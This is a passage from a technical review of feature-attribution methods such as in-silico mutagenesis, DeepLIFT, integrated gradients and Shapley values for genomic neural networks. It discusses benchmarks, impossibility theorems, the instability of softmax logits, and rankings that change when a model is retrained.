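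In-silico mutagenesis (ISM) also has an advantage in the deletion test because the two procedures are similar. If both use the same replacement, ISM ranks the feature with the largest single effect first, so no other ranking can produce a larger fall at the first step.

ISM can lose this lead as more features are removed if some are redundant. For example, y = 4 × EITHER(x1, x2) + x3 outputs 5 when all three features are present. ISM scores them 0, 0 and 1, so the test removes x3 first, and the output falls to 4, stays at 4, then falls to 0. DeepLIFT scores them 2, 2 and 1, so the output stays at 5, then falls to 1 and 0. ISM's order gives the lower output after one removal, but DeepLIFT's gives the smaller area under the curve.

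### Removing features and retraining

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced remove and retrain (ROAR), a test that avoids unfamiliar inputs. The researcher removes the highest-scoring features from the data, trains a new network on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on data with these gaps, the test inputs resemble its training data.

However, the scores described the old network. Suppose that motifs A and B nearly always occur together and the old network relied only on A. A faithful method gives A high scores, so ROAR removes A. The new network learns to use B and is almost as accurate as the old one, which makes the scores look wrong. ROAR therefore measures whether the remaining data can replace a feature, not whether a particular network used it.

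Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, ruled out ROAR for their network, which takes more than half a million genetic variants as input, because they would have had to retrain the network after each round of removals.

### Benchmarks with planted answers

Another approach is to plant features known to matter and check whether they get high scores, as with the simulated GATA1 and TAL1 sequences. Two more recent benchmarks used real human DNA, and both show how much the results depend on what counts as the right answer.

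Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, studied a network that recognises where cells start translating a gene into a protein. They took 1,195 sequences of 203 letters that the network had correctly classified as start sites and made every single-letter change outside the start signal itself. Of the 717,000 mutants, 18,682 changed the network's answer to "not a start site". They scored the letters in these mutants with seven attribution methods and checked whether the highest score fell at the mutation. They also counted a score as correct if it fell anywhere in the same codon, the three letters that specify one protein building block. For mutations in the Kozak sequence, the stretch around the start signal, a high score anywhere in that stretch was enough.

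Layer-wise relevance propagation did best, at 45.1%, followed by integrated gradients at 44.3%, Guided Backpropagation at 42.0% and DeepLIFT at 41.9%. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, scored 7.0%. The study didn't include ISM or gradient-times-input.

Results varied much more between kinds of mutation than between the leading methods. DeepLIFT located 96.7% of the mutations that created a stop codon, which ends the protein early, but only 2.3% of the other mutations after the start site. Choosing a position at random would find the right codon about 1.5% of the time.

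Ozbulak and colleagues do not explain this gap, but part of it may come from how they defined the right answer. A mutation can change the network's prediction without being the most important feature. Suppose a sequence has a logit of 0.2, including a contribution of −3 from an unfavourable feature. A mutation that lowers the logit by 0.3 would make it negative and change the prediction, but a faithful map would still give the unfavourable feature the larger score, and so would fail the test. A new stop codon is easier to find, probably because it is a strong signal in its own right.

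Reynolds and Pan trained a network to predict height from the DNA of about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They added 400 artificial variants that correlated with people's real heights in four ways. Each copy of an additive variant has an effect, a single copy of a dominant variant has the full effect, and a recessive variant has an effect only if a person has two copies. The remaining 100 variants formed pairs that correlated with height only in combination. The table gives the proportion of each kind that ranked in the top 1% of all variants. SmoothGrad averages the scores over many copies of the input with added random noise.

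| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Linear test of each variant separately | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Integrated gradients gave almost the same results as DeepLIFT. Plain gradients also did best on a test of false positives, in which the researchers gave a network a scrambled copy of every real variant and counted how many copies ranked highly. Reynolds and Pan concluded that plain gradients had the best overall balance.

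DeepLIFT's poor result for dominant variants probably comes from its reference, which had the most common genotype at every variant, so anyone with that genotype scored zero there. Only 10 to 14% of people carried a planted dominant variant, and the researchers ranked variants by their average score over everyone. If a variant has a slope of 0.1 and 12% of people carry one copy, the average slope is 0.1 but the average DeepLIFT score is about 0.012. SmoothGrad may have helped so much because it adds noise to the inputs, so they no longer match the reference exactly.

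On this reading, DeepLIFT wasn't wrong about the network. A rare variant accounts for little of the average difference between people and the reference, even if it matters a lot to those who carry it. The low results for recessive and interacting variants are also ambiguous, because the network may never have learned those effects. Planting an effect ensures that it is in the data, but a faithful method can't recover it from a network that didn't learn it.

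Niwarthana and colleagues found an example of this limit when they planted 30 variants with dominant or interacting effects in simulated people whose DNA came from real populations. With 2,000 people, ISM scored 0.48 on a measure of how well it recovered the planted variants, where chance is 0.018 and a perfect score is 1. With 200 people, about the size of their Parkinson's study, ISM scored 0.15 and their own method scored 0.19. They warn against treating the top-ranked variants in a study of that size as causes of disease, however well the scores do on deletion tests.

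### The 2026 audit of DNA models

In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) combined several of these tests in an audit of three large DNA models: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3. For each of five human proteins, they trained the networks to tell bound stretches of DNA from unbound ones. CTCF and MAX were meant to be easy cases with strong motifs. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a network might predict their binding from letter composition alone. GATA1 has a short, variable motif, which tests how precisely a method can locate a site.

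The audit compared five attribution methods:

- DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and ISM.
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions for altered copies of the input.
- The categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one position alters the letters that the network predicts at other positions. Zhou and colleagues averaged these effects to get one score per position.

The methods often disagreed. The highest average rank correlation between two methods' scores, ignoring signs, was 0.373, for ISM and LIME. The correlation between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian was −0.021. Zhou and colleagues also listed each method's 20 highest-scoring positions and, for each pair of methods, divided the number of positions on both lists by the number on either list. The highest average ratio was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

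These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. Suppose two methods give their highest scores to the same 20 letters in a 200-letter sequence, but rank those 20, and the other 180, in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would average only 0.27, even though they agree completely on which 20 letters matter most. An overlap of 0.494 also means that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients shared about 13 of their top 20 positions, although the paper says they shared fewer than half. Most other pairs overlapped less, so the methods did still disagree.

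Some disagreement is also to be expected because the methods measure different things. In the function 4 × EITHER(x1, x2) + x3, ISM ranks x3 first and DeepLIFT ranks it last, and both rankings are correct. The categorical Jacobian doesn't explain the binding prediction, since it concerns the network's predictions of the letters themselves.

No method did best overall in deletion and insertion tests either. For CTCF in Nucleotide Transformer v3, predicted binding fell fastest when deletions followed ISM's ranking, then LIME's and integrated gradients', and slowest when they followed DeepLIFT's or the categorical Jacobian's. Integrated gradients had the smallest area under the deletion curve for most of the five proteins in that network, but its results varied widely between sequences. ISM's success with CTCF is hard to interpret because the deletion test resembles ISM's procedure.

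For SP1 and TBP, the deletion area was close to 1 for every method, meaning that the network kept predicting binding confidently until most of the letters were gone. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably found the features behind the prediction. But if the evidence is spread over the whole sequence, no ranking would make the prediction fall quickly. A random ranking would help to show how much better any method could do. Zhou and colleagues recommend that comparison to others, but their own audit reports only how the five methods compare with each other.

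The last test checked the maps against binding sites listed in UniBind, a database built from experiments. For each sequence, Zhou and colleagues found the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured how much of the known site it covered. In Nucleotide Transformer v3, the median overlap for CTCF was above 0.5 with every method. It was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for GATA1 and MAX, although MAX was supposed to be easy. For SP1 and TBP, most sequences had an overlap close to zero with every method.

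This is strong evidence that a biologist shouldn't use these maps to locate SP1 or TBP sites, but weaker evidence against the attribution methods, because the networks may have been relying on letter composition. Zhou and colleagues matched the unbound sequences to the bound ones by chromosome and length, but they don't mention matching them by GC content. If they didn't, a network could recognise many SP1 sequences from their high GC content alone. A faithful map of that network would spread its scores over the Gs and Cs and so fail the test.

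Breaking the known site and running the network again would help distinguish the two explanations. If the prediction hardly changes, it doesn't require that site, and a low score there may be correct. If the prediction falls sharply, a low score understates the site's importance. Training with unbound sequences that have the same GC content as the bound ones would also help, because composition alone would no longer separate the two groups.

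### How published studies check their maps

Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts mentioned interpretability methods and genomics or related subjects. They used a language model to identify how each paper had checked its explanations. One of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 papers and agreed with 98% of the model's answers.

They found that 86% of the papers used only one method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the explanations made sense, and only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested them in a laboratory. Most papers showed one to three successful examples and didn't say how many others the researchers had examined. The search covered terms such as "protein" and "gene expression", so the figures describe a much broader field than DNA sequence models.

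A few good examples are weak evidence of how often a method works. In the audit, Zhou and colleagues could easily have shown either an SP1-style failure or a map that matched the known site perfectly, depending on which sequence they chose. They recommend reporting results for every test sequence and choosing laboratory targets at random from across the range of scores before doing the experiments. These steps take little effort and would help prevent selective reporting whatever attribution method a study used.

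The advice to use at least three methods, and to stop if they strongly disagree, is less convincing. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are closely related, so they can agree because they share a weakness. ISM and DeepLIFT can disagree because two sites are redundant, which may be what a biologist wants to know. Disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that all the maps are unreliable.

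### Whether one ranking of methods is possible

Plain gradients performed best in Reynolds and Pan's benchmark, but they did worse than gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT and ISM in the deletion tests by Niwarthana and colleagues. The two studies used different networks and data, so the reversal could be a coincidence. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen even for a single prediction of a single model.

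Their example has four features. The model outputs 20 when all are present, and removing each one separately lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three possible sets of scores using three published measures of faithfulness:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the scores and the actual changes in output. In this example, the changes come from removing one feature at a time. Lower is better.
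- Sufficiency is how far the output falls when only the top two features remain. Lower is better, because the top features should support the prediction by themselves.
- Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the top two features are removed. Higher is better.

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
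| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each set of scores does best on one measure. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 are what ISM would give if it removed features instead of substituting letters, so ISM has an infidelity of zero here by definition. But its top two features do worst on both of the other measures, because removing features together has different effects from removing them separately.

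Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement can't resolve this kind of conflict. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a list of scores can be interpreted in different ways. A reader might take the scores as predictions of the effect of removing each feature, or as a way to identify a few features that are enough to support the output. These interpretations need different tests, and the choice between them depends on how someone will use the explanation.

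They illustrate this with the reasons US lenders must give when refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either item on the notice. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check the record of credit use, even if it was wrong.

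Scoring each item by the effect of correcting it would solve that problem but, like ISM, would miss both items when either one alone is enough to trigger the same penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask anyone evaluating an explanation to state which comparison they are making and why it suits the purpose. They don't propose a universal replacement for Shapley values.

Researchers can rank attribution methods for a particular purpose, but no single ranking holds for all purposes. For a biologist who plans to change one letter, the relevant test is whether the scores predict the effects of single changes, which ISM measures directly in the model. Someone designing a shorter promoter needs to know which letters are enough alone. The test for this is to keep the highest-scoring letters, replace the rest with several background sequences, and check whether the predicted activity persists.

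## What can be proved about the limits of attribution scores

A biologist who plans to change one letter needs a score that predicts how the change will affect the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove that many methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, can't guarantee such a score. A model with a single input is enough to show why.

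### Equal scores for opposite behaviour

Suppose a model takes one number, z. The reference is z = 0 and the input to explain is z = 1. Here are three such models:

- RISING: y = z
- PEAKED: y rises from 0 at z = 0 to 2 at z = 0.5, then falls to 1 at z = 1 and keeps falling
- DIPPED: y falls from 3 at z = 0 to 0.5 at z = 0.5, and from there on y = z

| Model | Output at z = 0 | Output at z = 1 | Score under completeness | Slope at z = 1 |
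|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISING | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PEAKED | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| DIPPED | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output minus the reference output. RISING and PEAKED therefore both score 1, although raising z increases RISING's output and decreases PEAKED's. RISING and DIPPED behave identically near z = 1, but their scores have opposite signs.

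A rule that uses only the score to predict whether raising z will raise the output must treat RISING and PEAKED alike. If it is right about RISING with probability p, it is right about PEAKED with probability 1 − p, so it cannot guarantee better accuracy on both models than a coin flip. PEAKED is simple enough for a network with two ReLUs to compute, since for any z above 0 it equals 4 × ReLU(z) − 6 × ReLU(z − 0.5).

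The theorem extends this to models with many features. It has four premises:

- Completeness: if there are several references, the scores add up to the output minus the average reference output.
- Linearity: if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
- A rich enough class of models: for any behaviour near the input that the user wants to test for, the class includes models that behave that way there and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
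- A reference outside the neighbourhood of interest: the feature takes continuous values, and at least some of its reference values lie beyond the changes the user is asking about. In the example, the reference is 0 and the question concerns z near 1.

No test based on the attribution score alone is guaranteed to beat guessing. If a test is right at least 90% of the time for every model in which raising the feature raises the output, then it is right at most 10% of the time for some model in which raising the feature lowers the output.

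The proof relies on the gap between the input and the reference. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the input and any score, then draw a straight line from the edge of the neighbourhood towards the reference, with a slope that produces that score. In DIPPED, for example, y = z down to 0.5 and the slope is −5 below that, so the output at the reference is 3 and the score is −2. To handle more features, Bilodeau and colleagues add separate functions of the other features, which by linearity don't affect the first feature's score.

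The theorem concerns what users can infer from the scores of methods that have both completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite one such inference as an example, from a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. That inference can fail. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, each feature's Shapley value is zero, because adding it first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1. Yet removing either feature would change the output from 0 to 1.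 The conclusion about the trials may still be correct, but it needs other evidence.

### What follows for DeepLIFT, in-silico mutagenesis and DNA

Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss DeepLIFT, in-silico mutagenesis (ISM) or DNA, so what follows is inference from their premises.

DeepLIFT satisfies completeness, so it also gives RISING and PEAKED a score of 1. For PEAKED, the Rescale rule assigns 4 to z through one ReLU and −3 through the other. With several features, the theorem doesn't formally cover DeepLIFT, because DeepLIFT isn't always linear in the required sense. For example, LATE and EARLY compute the same function, so a network that subtracts EARLY from LATE always outputs 0. Both features should then score 0, but at (3, 1) Rescale gives them −0.5 and 0.5. The same counterexamples still apply to DeepLIFT when a network handles each feature in separate units and adds the results,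 because DeepLIFT then scores each feature as if it were alone.

The proof assumes continuous features, but DNA's are discrete. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few possible values, but a position in DNA has only four. A milder version of the problem remains. Suppose a position holds a G, the reference has an A there, and no other position affects the output. One model outputs 1 for G and 0 for the other letters. Another outputs 1 for G, 0 for A, and 3 for C or T. With completeness, the G scores 1 in both models, which correctly describes the effect of having a G instead of an A. But replacing the G with a C would lower the first model's output by 1 and raise the second's by 2.

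ISM tries all three replacements, so it finds changes of −1, −1 and −1 in the first model and −1, 2 and 2 in the second. The theorem does not apply to ISM because ISM lacks completeness, as its totals of 0 for EITHER and 2 for BOTH show. ISM also measures the effect of a single-letter change directly. A map that condenses the three results into one score per position loses some of this information. DeepLIFT's hypothetical contributions would also distinguish these two models if each model were a weighted sum of the four entries, but in a network with interactions they are only estimates.

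The theorem also doesn't cover slopes, which distinguish RISING from PEAKED. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the slope correctly shows whether a model is sensitive to a feature, while methods with completeness and linearity aren't guaranteed to do better than guessing. But how small depends on the model, and replacing one DNA letter with another is a large change.

### Whether trained models behave this badly

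The theorem describes the worst case, and training may rarely produce models like PEAKED. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the training data or the learning algorithm could add structure that makes the scores informative. They address this possibility with a calculation and experiments.

The calculation concerns models of the form y = az^n − z, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 and an input of z = 1, the score averaged over two references, −0.8 and 0.8, is 0.36a − 1, and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens for 31% of models.

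The paper states that the signs disagree for more than a quarter of models whenever the references have an average z^n between 0.5 and 1, but its proof also requires the references to average zero. With a single reference of 0.8, the score is 0.36a − 0.2, and the signs disagree for only about 2% of models. Errors can therefore be common even in very simple models, but their frequency depends heavily on the reference.

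The experiments used five tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three sets of images (digits, clothing and small photographs). For each data set, the researchers trained 10 networks from different random seeds. The networks' average accuracy was between 80% and 100%, except on abalone, where the task was to predict age. They then computed scores for 20 test inputs and used them to answer two questions about each feature:

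- Would raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- Is the output unusually sensitive to the feature?

To find the true answers, they ran each network on 20 copies of the input, with the feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For images, they tested 10 randomly chosen pixels.

Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, plain gradients and two other methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better. Every method performed close to guessing on the image data. The results were similar when the researchers varied the size of the shifts from 1% to 50% of the feature's range.

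Part of the failure on the first question probably comes from how Bilodeau and colleagues read the scores. They took a higher score as evidence that raising the feature would increase the output, which can be wrong even for a straight line. If y = 2z, the reference is 0 and the input is −1, the score is −2, but raising z still raises the output. Dividing the score by the input's difference from the reference would give the correct slope of 2. This sign reversal may explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with a reference of all zeros, which is the average of each feature in the tables, than with each feature's minimum, which no input lies below. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule because other researchers use scores like this, so the experiments are a fair warning about that practice, but they don't measure how well a more careful reader would do.

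The image results are also hard to interpret. Gradients should have worked for small enough shifts, yet they did no better than guessing, possibly because changing a single pixel barely affects the output. With the smallest shifts, the researchers sometimes found no change because of rounding.

The networks included no DNA models, and the methods included neither DeepLIFT nor ISM. The CRISPR edits guided by BPNet and ChromBPNet had the predicted effects in the few regions tested, so attributions can help find influential letters in trained sequence models. But the theorem shows that this cannot be guaranteed to work for any particular letter and network.

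### Running the model many times

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. To find out whether a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray, for example, a researcher could change the watermark's pixels at random many times and record whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. This test never detects reliance where there is none, but it can miss a change in the output that occurs only between the tested values.

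They therefore need a limit on how steeply the output can change. For 10 pixels, shifts of 5% and a threshold of 1%, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, if the output never changes faster than the pixels do. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Assuming such a limit doesn't help methods with completeness and linearity, because the counterexamples can satisfy it too.

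Three extra runs of the model are enough to test every possible change to a single DNA position. This requires no assumption about how steeply the output changes, because there are no values between the letters. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of positions changed together. Ten positions have 4^10 possible sequences, so testing every alternative to the original takes 1,048,575 runs.

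Three other theorems limit what scores can do without such runs, as Bilodeau and colleagues describe:

- Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that if scores change continuously with the input, they can fail to show which way to change a feature. For y = z², moving away from zero raises the output, so the right advice is to raise z at 0.1 and lower it at −0.1. A continuous score that gives this advice must pass through zero in between, where it recommends no change.
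- Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove that scores with completeness can't depend only on the model's weights at the input, even if the model is made of straight pieces. Within a piece, the output changes with the input while the weights stay the same, so scores based only on the weights can't keep adding up to the right total.
- Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove that for any method based on altered inputs, there is some neighbourhood where the attribution doesn't match the model.

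### Adding the same function to every logit

A classifier's softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between its class logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily.

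Suppose a model has logits of 2x1 for "bound" and 0 for "unbound", and both inputs are 1. Gradient-times-input for "bound" is (2, 0). Adding 5x2 to both logits changes it to (2, 5), so x2 gets the higher score even though it has no effect on the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT with a reference of (0, 0) also changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5). So does ISM if the user records the logit, because removing x2 lowers it by 5. If the user records the probability instead, ISM correctly gives x2 a score of zero.

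*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* demonstrates this on a trained network.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, an image classifier, that gives the same outputs as the original. Heat maps based on the altered logits tend to highlight the upper left corner whatever the image shows, while maps based on the probabilities don't change. The paper notes that the same concern extends to methods based on finite differences, such as DeepLIFT. It also points out that, even without tampering, two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs near an input but very different logit gradients.

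The problem affects models that use a softmax, including BPNet, which uses one to distribute predicted binding along the sequence. A model with a single logit and a sigmoid, such as one that predicts whether a protein binds, is unaffected because any change to that logit changes the probability.

Probabilities saturate, which is a reason to explain logits instead, but Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients. Explaining the difference between two logits addresses both concerns. The difference doesn't level off as the probability approaches 1, and any function added to both logits cancels. Subtracting a feature's average contribution across all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend, has a similar effect. In the example, it removes x2's contribution to both classes.

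Gradients of the probabilities can also be unreliable, because two models with almost identical predictions can have very different gradients. A ripple of height 0.001 in the output can have a slope of 10 if it repeats quickly enough. ISM is much less vulnerable, because if two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.001, their ISM results can't differ by more than 0.002.

Logit gradients often highlight the object in a photograph, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also contain information the softmax doesn't need, about what typical members of each class look like. They tested this with four versions of an image classifier for 100 kinds of object. One was a standard network. The second was trained with a penalty that made the logits describe typical images better, and the third with a penalty designed to make them describe typical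 images worse. The fourth was trained with a penalty on steep gradients, which turned out to have a similar effect to the first penalty.

They then used each version's gradients to choose the least important pixels and replaced those pixels in the standard network's input. The standard network stayed more accurate when they used gradients from either of the first two versions than when they used its own. A gradient map can therefore do well on a deletion test partly because it reflects the structure of the images, rather than how the network under study tells the classes apart.

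### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

The theorems so far concern scores for a given model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when someone trains the same kind of model again with a different random seed. They prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties if retrained models disagree about the order of some pair:

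- Faithful: it places A above B whenever the model gives A a higher score.
- Stable: it is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with whether the scores add up to the output difference.

The proof is short. Suppose one model scores A above B and another scores B above A. A complete ranking must place one of the two first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models.

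This proof doesn't assume that features are correlated, although the paper's subtitle attributes the impossibility to correlated features. Correlation is used in separate arguments about why models disagree. If two features are exactly interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model produces an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order, provided that the type of model has no built-in preference between them. Caraker and colleagues argue that ordinary random training will therefore produce both rankings. They acknowledge that they have only an informal argument for one step, that a trained model almost never gives two correlated features exactly equal importance.

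They checked the work in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The main theorem needs no assumptions beyond the disagreement between models. The Lean code also covers more specific results, such as how much boosted decision trees favour one of two correlated features, but these rest on additional assumptions. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees use it. In the researchers' own tests, the ratio of importance to use varied considerably from feature to feature, especially in deeper trees. Lean confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but measurements are needed to find out whether a particular kind of model meets them.

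Correlation between two features isn't enough on its own to make their ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 sets of boosted trees on breast cancer data and ranked the features by the average size of their Shapley values over many patients. Two measures of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. In a survey of 77 public data sets, 52 had at least one correlated pair that changed order in more than 10% of retrainings.

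Neural networks were less stable than trees on the breast cancer data. Across 20 networks, 87% of all feature pairs changed order more than 10% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly estimated the Shapley values of one fixed network, only 11% of pairs were that unstable, so most of the instability came from retraining.

These tests didn't include DNA models, but they have a clear implication for them. Suppose motifs A and B nearly always occur together, and either is enough to predict binding. One training run may produce a network that relies on A, and another may produce one that relies on B. Each network can have a perfectly faithful attribution map, but no single ranking of the two motifs can match both maps. ISM doesn't avoid this problem, because the networks themselves differ. The ISM maps from the two training runs that Sasse and colleagues compared differed considerably. A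 biologist who sees A ranked above B in one network therefore has little evidence that A matters more in the cell.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be reliably separated. In simulations with correlated features, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which features changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. Averaging worked less well for the two measures of nucleus size, which still changed order 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so presumably every average of 50 was the same.

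Scores averaged across networks describe what this kind of model tends to rely on, which can differ from what any one network relies on. Explaining a particular network's prediction still requires that network's own scores. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the networks share. If motif A is easier to learn than motif B, most of the trained networks may rely on A, and the average will rank A first even if only B affects binding in the cell.

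## Why the scores do not say how or why a model decides

An attribution map gives one number per letter of the sequence. Many different sets of steps, learned for different reasons, could produce the same numbers, so the map does not show how a network reaches its output or why it learned to compute it that way. Suppose a network counts the GATAA sites in a sequence and predicts binding when the count passes a threshold. Describing these steps explains how the network reaches its output. Explaining why it uses them requires something about the training data or the training objective. For example, the network might have learned to count sites because, in the experiment that supplied the training data, the protein bound more often to sequences with several of them.

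### Equal maps from different computations

The toy functions show the gap. The table adds a fourth, ALWAYS ON, which outputs 1 for every input. The input is still (1, 1), and DeepLIFT's reference is still (0, 0).

| Method | EITHER | BOTH | HALF EACH | ALWAYS ON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| In-silico mutagenesis | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

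DeepLIFT can't tell the first three functions apart. In-silico mutagenesis (ISM) and gradient-times-input can, but they give EITHER the same zeros as ALWAYS ON.

Using DeepLIFT and ISM together separates all four functions, but with three sites, different functions can again get the same scores. For example, one function might output 1 if at least one of the three sites is present, and another only if at least two are. When all three are present, removing any one leaves two, so ISM gives three zeros for both functions. DeepLIFT gives each site a third for both, provided that the network treats the sites alike. A map of n sites contains only n numbers, while a function of n sites can have a different output for each of the 2^n combinations of present and absent sites.

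As these examples show, two models can reach an output in different ways and still have the same attribution map. An account of how a model reached its output would have to differ between the two, so a single map is not such an account.

Every useful account of a network's computation leaves things out, and two networks that differ only in some trivial rearrangement could reasonably share one. The first premise is too strict for such differences, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A biologist would expect an account of the computation to include whether one site is enough or both are necessary.

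### Maps of many inputs

A better objection is that we can compute more than one map. With (1, 0) as the reference, only the second site differs from the input, and DeepLIFT gives it 0 in EITHER, 1 in BOTH and 0.5 in HALF EACH. Clustering the maps of mutated sequences, as SEAM does, also separates the three functions.

In principle, if a method satisfies completeness, its maps of every possible input determine all of the model's outputs, up to a constant. ISM maps do too, because the effects of single changes can be added up along a chain from one sequence to another. For EITHER, removing the first site from (1, 1) does not change the output, and then removing the second lowers it by 1, so the outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0) differ by 1. But there are about 10^120 possible sequences of 200 letters, so any real analysis covers only a tiny sample of them.

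Even a complete set of outputs would leave the steps unknown. Here is another network that gives the same outputs as EITHER for all four combinations of sites:

BACKUP: y = x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1)

In EITHER, the hidden unit is active only when both sites are absent, and its activity lowers the output. In BACKUP, the hidden unit is active only when the second site is present without the first, and its activity raises the output. ISM gives the two networks identical maps for every input because it uses only their outputs. But if the hidden unit were switched off, EITHER would output 1 for every sequence, while BACKUP would ignore the second site.

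DeepLIFT uses activities inside the network, so it can give different scores to networks with the same outputs, as it does for LATE and EARLY. For BACKUP at (1, 1), the Rescale rule gives (1, 0) if the software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero. A network that just outputs x1 gets the same scores, so a reader can tell from them that BACKUP differs from EITHER, but not what BACKUP does.

A biologist who needs only the network's predictions can ignore this difference, but it matters to someone who wants to edit the network or predict how it will behave on untested sequences.

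### Motif or letter composition

A map can correctly highlight a region without showing which property of the region the model used. Suppose one network outputs the number of letters that match the motif TATAAT at a certain position, and another outputs the number of As and Ts there. For a sequence with a perfect TATAAT, both networks output 6, and gradient-times-input gives each of the six letters a score of 1. The two maps are identical and spell out the motif.

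The full ISM grid distinguishes the two networks, because replacing a T with an A lowers the first network's output by 1 but doesn't change the second's. Scrambling the sequence is a stronger test. ATATTA has the same letters as TATAAT, but none is in the right place, so the first network's output falls to 0 while the second's stays at 6.

*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) applies this kind of control to genomic language models, which learn to predict DNA letters from the letters around or before them. A bacterial promoter with a damaged TATAAT box can still work if it has an UP element, a stretch rich in A and T. The UP element helps only if it is upstream of another box, TTGACA. Cheng and Zhang built damaged promoters with the UP element in the right place and scrambled versions with the same letters but the UP element in the wrong place. They compared the likelihoods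 that five models gave the two kinds of promoter.

The models gave the correct arrangement the higher likelihood only 40% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. In the three models that Cheng and Zhang examined further, likelihood rose with the proportion of A and T even when the motifs stayed the same, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. A scoring program with about 100 parameters and the expected positions built in was correct 98% of the time. A version that used only the boxes' relative positions was correct 92% of the time.

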